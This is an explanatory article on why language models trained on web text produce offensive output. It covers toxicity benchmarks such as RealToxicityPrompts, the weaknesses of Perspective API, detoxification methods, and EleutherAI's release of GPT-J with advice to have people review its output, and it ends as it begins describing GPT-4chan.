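# Offensive output from language models trained on web text: automatic filters and human review before publication

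## How offensive web text becomes offensive output, and where it can be stopped

A language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. It learns these likelihoods from a very large collection of writing, much of it copied from the web. Web text includes insults, slurs and crude sexual material, and a model trained on it can produce the same, sometimes in reply to a harmless request. Developers have two main ways to keep such text from the public. They can supply the model with an automatic filter, or they can release it without one and advise users to have a person check its output.

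### From prediction to insult

The first stage of training is pretraining. The model receives a passage from the collection, or corpus, and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make the token the writer used a little more probable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of "Mary had a little", which most people and most models would continue with "lamb". OpenAI describes repeating this process over trillions of words.

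Most openings allow more than one ending. Take "The referee last night was", and suppose that the corpus contains this opening 100 times, followed by "fair" 60 times, by "slow" 38 times and by an insult twice. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that really came next. Over the 100 cases the total penalty is

−(60 log p₁ + 38 log p₂ + 2 log p₃)

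where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the model's probabilities for "fair", "slow" and the insult. The total is smallest when the probabilities match the frequencies: 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. A probability of zero for the insult would be the worst possible choice, because the penalty becomes infinite the first time the insult turns up. Nothing in the procedure treats an insult differently from any other word. A real model seldom meets the same opening twice, but it uses the same parameters for similar sentences, so abuse of one referee in the corpus also makes abuse of another more probable.

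The model usually picks the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the example, about one continuation in fifty would contain the insult. A polite opening gives limited protection because it may be the first half of a common rude phrase. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found in *RealToxicityPrompts* that the innocuous openings most likely to lead to abuse tended to contain an opening quotation mark or end with an unfinished phrase such as "full of". The five models they tested also produced abusive text without a prompt, typically within 100 samples.

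### Why rare output still appears

If an answer has probability p of being offensive, it has probability 1 − p of being clean. The chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one offensive answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With two invented values of p:

| Answers (n) | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |
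| 100,000 | practically 100% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | over 99.9% |

In practice, the probability p differs from prompt to prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore replace (1 − p)^n with the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ), and they note that a few risky prompts often account for much of the danger. They also point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in public use answer billions a day.

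Real values of p can be very small. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million short answers from a small chat model for each of 20 everyday prompts and counted those that contained one common swear word. For 11 of the prompts, the word appeared in fewer than 1 answer in 100,000. For the other nine, the rate ranged from about 2 per 100,000, for a question about empathy with video game characters, to 24 per 100,000, for a request for a scene with Godzilla. A developer who tested the video game question 1,000 times would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing the word at all. If a million users had each asked that question once, the word would have appeared in about 18 answers. These figures cover only one small model and one word, and a larger model or a subtler kind of insult could give quite different ones.

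### What counts as offensive

In ordinary use, offensive text insults, demeans or disgusts its readers. Lewd text is crudely sexual but need not insult anybody. Researchers usually use "toxic", the broadest of the three terms. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects competing definitions and distinguishes explicit from implicit offence, which matters for any filter. Explicit offence uses swear words or slurs, while implicit offence relies on sarcasm, euphemism or shared background knowledge and may contain no bad words.

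Readers disagree about which text is offensive. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and there was some disagreement on 85% of the comments. The researchers had deliberately picked many borderline comments, so the figure for ordinary text is probably lower. Other things being equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+ as for those who did not. Participants who had experienced harassment themselves were also more likely to call a comment toxic.

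Outsiders sometimes object to a text more than members of the group it targets. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated text aimed at Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. Members also disagree among themselves. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found people in the same community divided over reclaimed slurs (words that a group has taken back for its own use), partly because written text often loses the speaker's intent. Setting also matters for lewd text, since a sentence that suits an adult novel would be out of place in a homework helper.

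### How Perspective API scores a text

Nobody can read millions of outputs, so researchers have relied on automatic scores. For most of a decade, the standard source was Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 for moderating online comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that tends to drive people out of a discussion. The service also scores insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text separately.

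To produce the toxicity score, Jigsaw asked people to rate internet comments on a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy". It then trained a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories, to predict those ratings from the text alone. By 2022 the training data came to 38 million records, according to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022). The classifier gives any new text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find it toxic.

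Gehman and colleagues read a Perspective score of 0.8 as an 80% probability that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw calibrated them on a sample in which half the comments were toxic, which is far from the mix in any real collection. The objection is strong, because the same score implies a much lower probability where toxic text is rare. In a half-toxic sample, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the text is toxic. If only 5% of the text in another collection is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. When Perspective put the likelihood of toxicity at 90%, only half of their participants agreed.

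Hartmann and colleagues list further weaknesses. The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but raters were told to accept either. The classifier receives one short text without information about the speaker, target or conversation, and it processes only the first 501 characters. Early versions scored a man's plain statement that he was gay as toxic. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

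Anyone who uses the score must also choose a threshold, the value above which a filter acts. Perspective's documentation suggests anything from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the purpose, according to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). Gehman and colleagues used 0.5, and 0.7 is also common. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more offensive text through. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are offensive. At a threshold of 0.5, a filter might flag 40 answers, of which 16 are offensive and 24 are false positives. Its recall, the share of offensive text that it catches, is then 80%, and its precision, the share of flagged text that is offensive, is 40%. At 0.9, the filter might flag only 10 answers, 9 of them offensive, which raises precision to 90% and cuts recall to 45%.

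Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as its last day. Jigsaw attributes the closure to falling demand for a standalone tool and will not help users move to another service. Replacements include OpenAI's free moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard, a downloadable model whose operator writes the definition of harmful text into the prompt. After the shutdown, no one will be able to recompute a decade of published scores, so Hartmann and colleagues archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

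### Four places to intervene

A developer can act before training by removing offensive text from the corpus. The crudest filter is a word list, which deletes every document that contains a banned word. A finer one scores each document with a classifier and deletes those above a threshold. When either filter removes text by mistake, the model can't learn from that text. Perspective flags African-American English and writing by LGBTQ+ people too often, so a filter built on it removes more of their text than of other people's. Developers may also use Perspective to test the finished model, but that test cannot detect the loss. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used Perspective both to filter training data and to test output, a Jigsaw manager said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

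Pretraining alone yields a base model, also called a raw model, which continues text in whatever vein the prompt suggests. Most public chatbots have also undergone post-training, in which developers use example answers and human ratings to teach the model to follow instructions and decline some requests. In the referee example, post-training makes the insult less likely. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) uses Perspective scores to compare the toxicity probability of Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B with that of its post-trained version. On harmless prompts, the probability was 20.3% for the base model and 2.6% for the post-trained version. On toxic prompts, it fell only from 98.8% to 62.8%. Post-training reduces p but not to zero, so offensive output is still likely over enough repetitions.

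An output filter works without changing the model. It is a separate program that reads the user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and blocks or flags text that scores above the threshold. If the model produces offensive text at rate p and the filter has recall r, the rate that gets through is p(1 − r). A filter with 90% recall cuts a rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, so the operator can serve ten times as many answers with the same risk of at least one failure. False positives harm users by removing acceptable text. Some methods instead steer the choice of words while the model is writing; *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) does this without altering the model's parameters.

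A person who reviews output before publication can consider context that a classifier never receives, such as who will read the text and whether a slur is a quotation. But at 20 seconds per answer, one person can review only 1,440 answers in an eight-hour day, so a service that produces a million answers a day would need nearly 700 reviewers. Many operators therefore use a filter to select which answers people review. Jigsaw designed Perspective partly for this purpose, to help moderators review comments. This saves labour, but the reviewers never see the offensive text that the filter misses.

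### Two meanings of "release"

Advice about checking text "before release" is ambiguous because "release" can refer to the model or to its output. A developer releases a model by making it available for use. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model on their own computers. Releasing output means publishing a text that the model wrote, such as a news item or a social media post.

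The developer decides whether to release each version of a model once, after testing a sample of its outputs. Whoever runs the model usually decides whether to publish each output, and may have to do so millions of times. The model card of GPT-J, a raw model from 2021, advises people to check outputs before releasing them, which leaves the checking to the user.

The distinction also determines which safeguards last. Corpus filtering and post-training shape the parameters, so their effects remain when someone downloads the model, although anyone who has the parameters can undo much of the effect with further training. An output filter is separate software, and a person who downloads the model can leave it out. Human review happens only if the user arranges it. A private chat hardly fits either meaning of release, since the answer goes straight to the person who asked. No reviewer could keep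 up with the conversation, so an output filter is the only check left once the model has written its answer.

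## GPT-2 and RealToxicityPrompts: measuring the problem

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a raw model pretrained on 40 gigabytes of English web text. A year later Gehman and colleagues tested how often GPT-2 and four similar models produced abusive text. Their collection of 100,000 sentence openings, RealToxicityPrompts, is still the usual test, and most of the figures researchers published in 2025 and 2026 come from it or a subset of it.

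### The openings and the two measures

RealToxicityPrompts took its sentences from OpenWebText, a public replica of GPT-2's corpus that holds about eight million web pages linked by Reddit users. Because abusive sentences are rare, the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They split each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 77,000 prompts scored below 0.5 and counted as non-toxic, and another 22,000 counted as toxic.

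Half of the original sentences scored 0.5 or more for toxicity as a whole, but only 22% of their openings did, so at least 27,000 of the non-toxic openings, more than a third, are the first halves of toxic sentences. The non-toxic openings would therefore lead a model towards abuse more often than random harmless sentences from the web.

Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening. The researchers then calculated two figures:

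- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all openings. It measures how bad a model's worst answer tends to be.
- Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

If the highest scores for three openings were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.57 and the toxicity probability 0.67.

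| Model | Toxicity probability, non-toxic openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings | Expected maximum, non-toxic | Expected maximum, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| CTRL | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 in this test, but its results were almost the same, so size alone evidently did not prevent toxic output.

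### What 48% means for a single answer

A toxicity probability of 0.48 does not mean that half of GPT-2's answers were toxic, since each opening had 25 chances to produce one. If every opening carried the same risk p, then

1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.48, so p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6% per continuation. The same sum gives 8.1% for toxic openings.

Some openings stop in the middle of a common insult, while others almost always lead to clean text. A risky opening may yield five toxic continuations out of 25, yet it counts only once toward the toxicity probability. The true average rate must therefore be higher than the 2.6% that equal risk across openings would imply. For example, if 40% of the openings carried a risk of 10% per continuation and the other 60% a risk of 0.8%, the toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but the average rate would be 4.5%.

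Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) report a replication in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. They ran GPT-2 with the same settings but drew only one continuation per opening, and 4.2% of the continuations scored as toxic. This result fits the argument but is only a rough check, because they used a subset of the openings, describe them as non-toxic in one place and mostly non-toxic in another, and scored the continuations with a later version of Perspective.

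When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, a set of 25 texts had a 33% chance of including at least one toxic text. Every text started from the same point, so each had the same chance of being toxic, which works out to 1.6%.

### Tracing the abuse to the corpus

Gehman and colleagues also scored the training text for toxicity. In OpenWebText, 2.1% of documents were toxic. In GPT-2's own corpus, 4.3% were toxic, or roughly 340,000 documents, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit forums.

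At least 63,000 documents in GPT-2's corpus had been linked on forums that Reddit later banned or quarantined (put behind a warning and restricted access). About 40,000 of them came from The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 from a banned white-nationalist forum. The real numbers are probably higher, because OpenAI's corpus has no record of where its documents came from, and the researchers could trace only the 2.3 million that also appear in OpenWebText. Links on the banned and quarantined forums often led to ordinary news articles, but documents linked there were toxic more often than others.

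These findings show that the training data contained abusive text, but not that the models learned abuse from it. GPT-1's results suggest that they may have. It was trained on novels and other books, and in a sample of 100,000 sentences from those books, 9.1% scored as toxic. GPT-1 also did worst of the five models on non-toxic prompts.

CTRL-Wiki is the language model CTRL with a Wikipedia code placed in front of the prompt. CTRL's developers trained it on Wikipedia, OpenWebText, books and other sources, with a code in front of each document to mark its origin. CTRL-Wiki was much less toxic than the other models when it wrote without a prompt, but it still reached 0.44 with non-toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues, who at one point describe it as trained on Wikipedia alone, conclude that the prompt can matter as much as the corpus. But by their own account of the set-up, the model had seen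 plenty of web text, so the 0.44 can't show how a model with a clean corpus would behave. It does suggest that asking for an encyclopaedic style helps little when the prompt is in a different style.

Another experiment in the same study gives much better evidence that toxic training text causes toxic output. The researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, then started again from the original GPT-2 and used the same number of documents from the most toxic end. On non-toxic openings, training on the least toxic documents cut the toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.23, and training on the most toxic raised it to 0.77. Without an opening, the figures were 0.09 and 0.93. The two sets of documents no doubt differed in subject as well as tone, but the model, the procedure and the amount of text were the same, so the gap is hard to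 explain except by the content of the documents.

### Remedies for GPT-2

The clean-text experiment was also one of five remedies that Gehman and colleagues compared:

| Remedy | Toxicity probability, non-toxic openings | Toxicity probability, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| "Non-toxic" label before the prompt | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Banned words | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Boosting of harmless words | 0.39 | 0.80 |
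| Further training on clean text | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Gradient steering (10 continuations, not 25) | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The word filter set the probability of any token that would complete a listed swear word or slur to zero. GPT-2 then produced a different token, but the sentence was often still an insult. Before using the label, the researchers trained GPT-2 further on documents marked as toxic or non-toxic. The boosting method raised the probability of tokens that rarely occur in toxic text.

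Gradient steering, which its inventors call PPLM, adjusts the model's internal state as it generates text. Before each token, a small toxicity classifier evaluates that state. The program calculates a small change that would lower the classifier's toxicity rating, applies it, and generates the token from the adjusted state. Each continuation took 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

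The delay also affected the comparison. To save time, the researchers drew only 10 continuations per opening with PPLM, which left fewer chances for a toxic one. If all openings carried the same risk, the 0.17 probability of at least one toxic continuation in 10 draws would become 0.37 in 25. Differences between openings would lower that number, so the comparable figure lies somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37. Further training on clean text, at 0.23, may have worked just as well.

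A developer who plans to release a raw model has to do further training only once, while steering makes users wait 70 times as long for every answer. Neither method made GPT-2's output safe to publish without review. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, with or without a remedy, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity.

### How far to trust the scores

Three of the authors rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts. Perspective's ratings matched theirs on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts, the kind the test depends on. With only 100 texts in each sample, part of that difference could be due to chance.

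Classifier errors matter more in this test than in ordinary use, because one flagged text out of 25 is enough to count against the model. If a model never wrote anything toxic and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of clean text, the chance of at least one false positive in 25 would be 1 − 0.99^25, giving the model a toxicity probability of 0.22. Some of GPT-2's 0.48 must come from false positives. Abuse that Perspective missed lowers the figure, and nobody has measured the net effect.

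The classifier used to score the test has also changed. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the 100,000 openings with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. This left 49% fewer toxic openings. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 models in a well-known ranking. GPT-2's 2020 score of 0.48 is therefore not comparable with a newer model's score from 2026 unless someone has run GPT-2 again alongside the newer model. Once Jigsaw closes the service, even that comparison will require a different classifier.

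### The test in other languages

RealToxicityPrompts covers only English. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built a larger version, *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, with 25,000 openings in each of 17 languages. They searched more than 100 million web documents, but in nine languages they found so little toxic text that they had to add translations. One reason for the shortage was that the makers of their main source had already deleted pages containing words on a list of bad words. The openings are much longer, at about 400 tokens, and they drew more abuse from the same models than the older tests did.

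The researchers ran 62 models on a sample of 5,000 openings per language. Base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281, and post-trained models scored clearly lower. The lowest average was 0.078, from a chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The post-training method made little difference. In Pythia, a family of base models with identical training data, toxicity rose with size up to about 2.8 billion parameters and then levelled off, which complicates the earlier finding that size hardly matters.

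Three multilingual models produced their most toxic text in Hindi and Czech, and their least toxic in Russian and Dutch. Jain and colleagues suspect that the Hindi results stem from scarce training text and from post-training that concentrates on English. Perspective has scored at least one Hindi insult far too low, so the models' Hindi output may be more toxic than its scores indicate.

Remedies also transfer poorly to languages other than English. *DExperts*, the steering method that Surana and colleagues tested, relies on extra models trained on clean and toxic text. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) identifies the shortage of good models of this kind outside English as a bottleneck. Some operators translate the output into English, clean it and translate it back, which risks changing its meaning.

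### Steering methods since PPLM

DExperts dates from 2021 and combines three models at every token. One is the model the user wants to run, another has had further training on non-toxic comments (the expert), and the last on toxic comments (the anti-expert). The combined probability of a token is proportional to

P(base) × (P(expert) / P(anti-expert))^α

where α sets the strength. If the anti-expert considers an insult ten times as likely as the expert does, then α = 1.5 divides the insult's weight by about 32.

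With this setting, Surana and colleagues cut GPT-2's toxic continuations from 4.2% to none, but the time per continuation rose from 0.2 to 2 seconds. They then tried ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that demean minority groups without using slurs. On ToxiGen, 1.5% of the continuations scored as toxic, but the true rate was probably higher because Perspective often misses this kind of veiled abuse.

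The perfect result did not hold for harder openings. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* includes a trial of DExperts on GPT-2 Large with the 1,199 openings that had provoked toxic text from all of the original models. The share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in three fell only from 63.9% to 56.2%. The two trials also differed in model size and in temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At the low temperature of the harder trial, a model nearly always picks the most likely token, and a modest change in the odds may not change which token that is.

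The same work introduces TIDE, a method whose only extra model is a toxicity classifier. A language model receives each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers. TIDE makes several copies of the prompt with small random changes to these numbers, lets the model continue each copy, and scores the results with Perspective. It then shifts the numbers in the direction that lowered the score and tries again, until a continuation scores below 0.5. The words of the prompt do not change. The trial mainly compared TIDE with RAD, a 2023 method in which a trained scoring model adjusts the odds of each candidate token.

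| Base model | No steering | RAD | TIDE | Seconds per prompt, RAD | Seconds per prompt, TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% | 6.7% | 0.3% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.8% | 8.5% | 0.2% | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 6.6% | 0.3% | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The percentages are the share of the 1,199 hard openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in three. TIDE's near-zero results are due in large part to the use of Perspective both to guide the method and to score its output. When the researchers scored the same continuations with another classifier, Detoxify, TIDE and RAD were almost equal on Llama, with average maximum scores of 0.123 and 0.127. TIDE remained clearly ahead only on Qwen3, where the comparison used a weaker setting of RAD. Both methods also made the text somewhat less fluent.

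These openings are the worst available, so the unsteered figures are a poor guide to ordinary use. The same Llama base model produced a toxic continuation for only 0.3% of the 23,679 milder openings in BOLD.

Other recent methods aim to need fewer resources or interfere less with the model. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (Tian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) blends the output of a small model trained on safe text into that of a larger one. On the hard openings, this lowered toxicity scores only slightly, from 41.59 to 41.07 for one model and from 41.87 to 38.59 in the best case. *CausalDetox* (2026) adjusts a few selected components of the base model Llama 3 8B, and in its published examples the model continues the sentence politely instead of refusing. An operator can also simply instruct the model to avoid toxic language. *Right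 Token, Right Time* (2026), which steers a model token by token, uses a long written instruction of this kind as its baseline, chosen after trials of many wordings. This is a sensible baseline because an instruction needs no special software.

### Recent base and post-trained models

Post-training has done more than any of these methods to make everyday output cleaner. Besides the Llama 3.1 pair, Zhang and colleagues tested base and post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and found a similar drop. Mistral's toxicity probability fell from 21.7% to 4.7% on non-toxic prompts and from 99.5% to 79.3% on toxic ones. Zhang and colleagues describe this measure as an average score, but several of the values exceed the average of the highest scores, which an average score cannot do. The values are more likely shares of prompts with at least one toxic answer, as in the original test.

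Prompts about minority groups remain a weak point. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) stress-tested four post-trained models from Meta and Alibaba with ToxiGen, and between 34% and 40% of their answers were toxic. Surana and colleagues found a rate of 1.5% for a steered GPT-2 on the same collection. A gap this wide probably reflects the choice of prompts and the scoring as much as the models.

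Later training can also undo part of the benefit. Many developers now train a finished chat model further so that it reasons step by step before it answers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared such reasoning models with the chat models they came from on about 1,200 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, scoring only the final answers. Average toxicity rose from 17.7% to 41.9% when developers had trained the model on worked examples of reasoning, and to 31.4% when they had rewarded it for correct solutions. An explicit instruction to avoid toxic language lowered the average to 13.5% for the chat models, but only to 40.9% for the models trained on worked examples.

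These are all fairly small models that anyone can download. Comparable figures for the largest commercial systems are scarce. According to Kini and colleagues, the technical reports for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cover safety and bias but give no toxicity results.

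## GPT-J: a raw model released with advice to have people check its output

GPT-J is a raw model like GPT-2, but its developer, EleutherAI, released it with written advice on handling offensive output. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an online chat group of volunteers who wanted an open copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) says it trained GPT-J on spare computing time from a Google research programme while waiting for the hardware to build a larger model.

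The group released the six-billion-parameter model in June 2021. Training had taken about five weeks, according to InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021), and the model matched a similarly sized version of GPT-3 on common tests. Anyone with slightly more than 12 gigabytes of memory could run it. The Apache 2.0 licence permits any use, including in commercial products, and sets no rules about what the model may write.

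### The Pile

EleutherAI trained GPT-J on an English corpus of its own making. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, describe 825 GiB of text (about 886 billion bytes) from 22 sources. They repeated the sources they thought best, so a full pass through the corpus includes Wikipedia three times and the web crawl once. With the repeats counted, the mixture looks like this:

| Kind of text | Number of sources | Share of training text |
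|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC, OpenWebText2) | 2 | 28% |
| Research papers, abstracts and grants | 5 | 27% |
| Books | 3 | 15% |
| Program code and technical questions | 2 | 13% |
| Court opinions and patents | 2 | 10% |
| Chat, comments, subtitles and emails | 5 | 4% |
| Wikipedia, mathematics, European Parliament | 3 | 4% |

Pile-CC is a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenWebText2 is an enlarged version of the Reddit-linked collection in which Gehman and colleagues found 2.1% of documents toxic. GPT-J trained on 402 billion tokens, about one full pass through the mixture.

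Gao and colleagues expected some of this text to be offensive and chose to "document rather than eliminate" it. They argued that text unsuitable for one application may be necessary for another, and they were building a corpus for general use. They also thought that cleaning the corpus was the wrong way to address the problem. A person can read a racist article without adopting its views, and they wanted future models to be able to do the same, though they admitted that no existing method could make this possible.

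The evidence supports them only in part. Gehman and colleagues had already shown, by retraining GPT-2, that the choice of training text clearly affects a raw model. Post-training, however, has since come fairly close to what Gao and colleagues hoped for, at least on harmless prompts. But GPT-J had no post-training, so its users received a model that had been trained on the offensive text but not trained to avoid producing it.

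### Measuring profanity without removing it

To show users what the Pile contained, Gao and colleagues ran it through profanity-checker, a free classifier trained on lists of swear words and a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments. They kept only the English sentences and calculated the share of words the classifier flagged in each source, then repeated the count on whole sentences. The Pile as a whole and most of its sources scored as less profane than Pile-CC.

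The researchers call the word count only a proxy, because a word may be profane in one sentence and harmless in another. They limited it to English partly because the classifier flagged the German article "die" in every context. But the classifier receives one word at a time, so it cannot distinguish the German article from the English verb "die", and medical papers and court opinions may still look more profane than they are. The count would also miss an insult made of ordinary words.

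Dilution also helps to explain the favourable result. If c is the share of flagged words in Pile-CC and d the share in everything else, the share for the whole Pile is

0.18c + 0.82d

With invented values of 0.5% for c and 0.1% for d, the total is 0.17%, about a third of the figure for the web crawl. The full dataset still contains every swear word in the crawl, and GPT-J trained on all of it. A prompt that resembles a web comment will probably make the model write like the crawl, however many patents the rest of the data contains.

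Gao and colleagues used profanity-checker only to measure profanity in the Pile, though some later accounts treat it as a filter that cleaned the dataset. The automatic filter they applied to Common Crawl selected for quality by comparing each page with OpenWebText2. It kept about 24% of the text, and a well-written page of abuse could pass.

They also left some sources out by hand. One was the record of debates in the US Congress since 1800, in which they found a large amount of extremely racist material. Another was Literotica, a website of user-written erotic stories. They had already processed the stories but dropped them because the stories contained racial fetishes and other stereotypes, needed more checking than any other source had been given, and would have been the only short fiction in the corpus. A profanity count would probably have rated the Congressional debates as clean, so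 the researchers found by reading what their program was not built to detect. But Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, call it impractical to check every text in the corpus.

### The model card and its history

A model card is a developer's description of a model, its uses and its known faults. GPT-J's card is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to the card's edit history (EleutherAI, 2021), the first version dates from August 5, 2021, two months after the model's release.

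That first version, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, contained both the warning and the advice. EleutherAI warns that the Pile contains "profanity, lewd, and otherwise abrasive language" and that GPT-J may produce socially unacceptable text, depending on the use. Offensive content may appear without warning because it is hard to predict how the model will respond to a given prompt. EleutherAI therefore recommends "having a human curate or filter the outputs before releasing them", both to remove offensive passages and to improve the text.

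EleutherAI probably copied the recommendation from the card for GPT-Neo, an older and smaller EleutherAI model. Both cards contain it, and the first version of GPT-J's card calls the model "GPT-Neo" in places and has blanks where the amount of training should be. The warning is thus based on what was in the corpus. The card's test results cover only abilities such as predicting the last word of a passage, not how often GPT-J writes something offensive.

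In this recommendation, a person does the filtering, and "releasing" refers to the output. EleutherAI's one paragraph of advice does not specify who should review the text, what they should reject or how many outputs they may skip. Users bear the expense of this review, which grows with every output.

On March 29, 2023, almost two years after the release, EleutherAI added a stricter warning that GPT-J is "not intended for deployment without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation" and cannot be used for "human-facing interactions". Fine-tuning means further training for a particular purpose. In the same edit, EleutherAI explained at length why GPT-J does not respond like ChatGPT, which suggests that it was writing mainly for people who expected a chatbot.

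The 2023 wording is stricter in tone, but its condition is easier to meet. The 2021 advice was to have a person check the output. Under the newer text, further training for any purpose could be enough by itself, and moderation could be automatic. EleutherAI has kept both passages in the model card, so a careful reader would still arrange human review.

### The case for releasing a raw model

EleutherAI's main argument for release was that researchers needed access. *Why Release a Large Language Model?* points out that some safety research requires a model's parameters, especially research on how its internal calculations produce its output. Connor Leahy, one of the founders, expected problems such as bias to arise when companies put these models straight into products, and he told VentureBeat that he hoped academics with access would investigate. In a statement to the US Senate, Biderman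 wrote that withholding GPT-3 had hindered research on its limitations and biases. Research on toxicity supports this claim. Gehman and colleagues could retrain and steer GPT-2 because its parameters were public, but they could do neither with GPT-3.

EleutherAI also argued that withholding a model would protect nobody. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had shown that building such a model took money but no secret method, and several companies had already built their own. EleutherAI guessed that the most dangerous 1% of users would cause more than 99% of the harm, and it expected those users to get a model anyway. But it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do. A year later, the group again concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the paper on its next and larger model.

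Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, did not agree with all of these arguments but was glad that EleutherAI had published them. He contrasted this with the silence of Google, which had supplied some of the computing power.

Gao and colleagues' view that suitability depends on the application also supports releasing a raw model. A novelist may want a bigoted character to talk like a bigot, and a researcher training a hate-speech detector needs examples of hate speech. A filter strict enough for a homework helper would hinder both. A raw model lets each of them choose a standard, which a human reviewer can apply with the text's purpose in mind. This argument is strong when the user reads the output before anyone else does, but much weaker when the output goes straight to strangers, who had no part in choosing the standard.

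The obvious objection is that nothing makes users follow the advice. Suppose that a model produces offensive text at rate p, that users send a share c of their output to a reviewer before publishing it, and that the reviewer catches a share r of the offensive text. The rate that reaches the public is then

p(1 − cr)

If users review only a tenth of what they publish, even perfect review reduces the offensive text by no more than a tenth. The quality of their judgement hardly matters when they review only a small share, and a developer who publishes the model's parameters can't control that share.

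### GPT-4chan

In 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained GPT-J further on posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, where racist and misogynist abuse is common. The posts came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), a public research collection of 134.5 million posts from June 2016 to November 2019. Kilcher then connected the new model, GPT-4chan, to bots that posted on the same board as if they were people.

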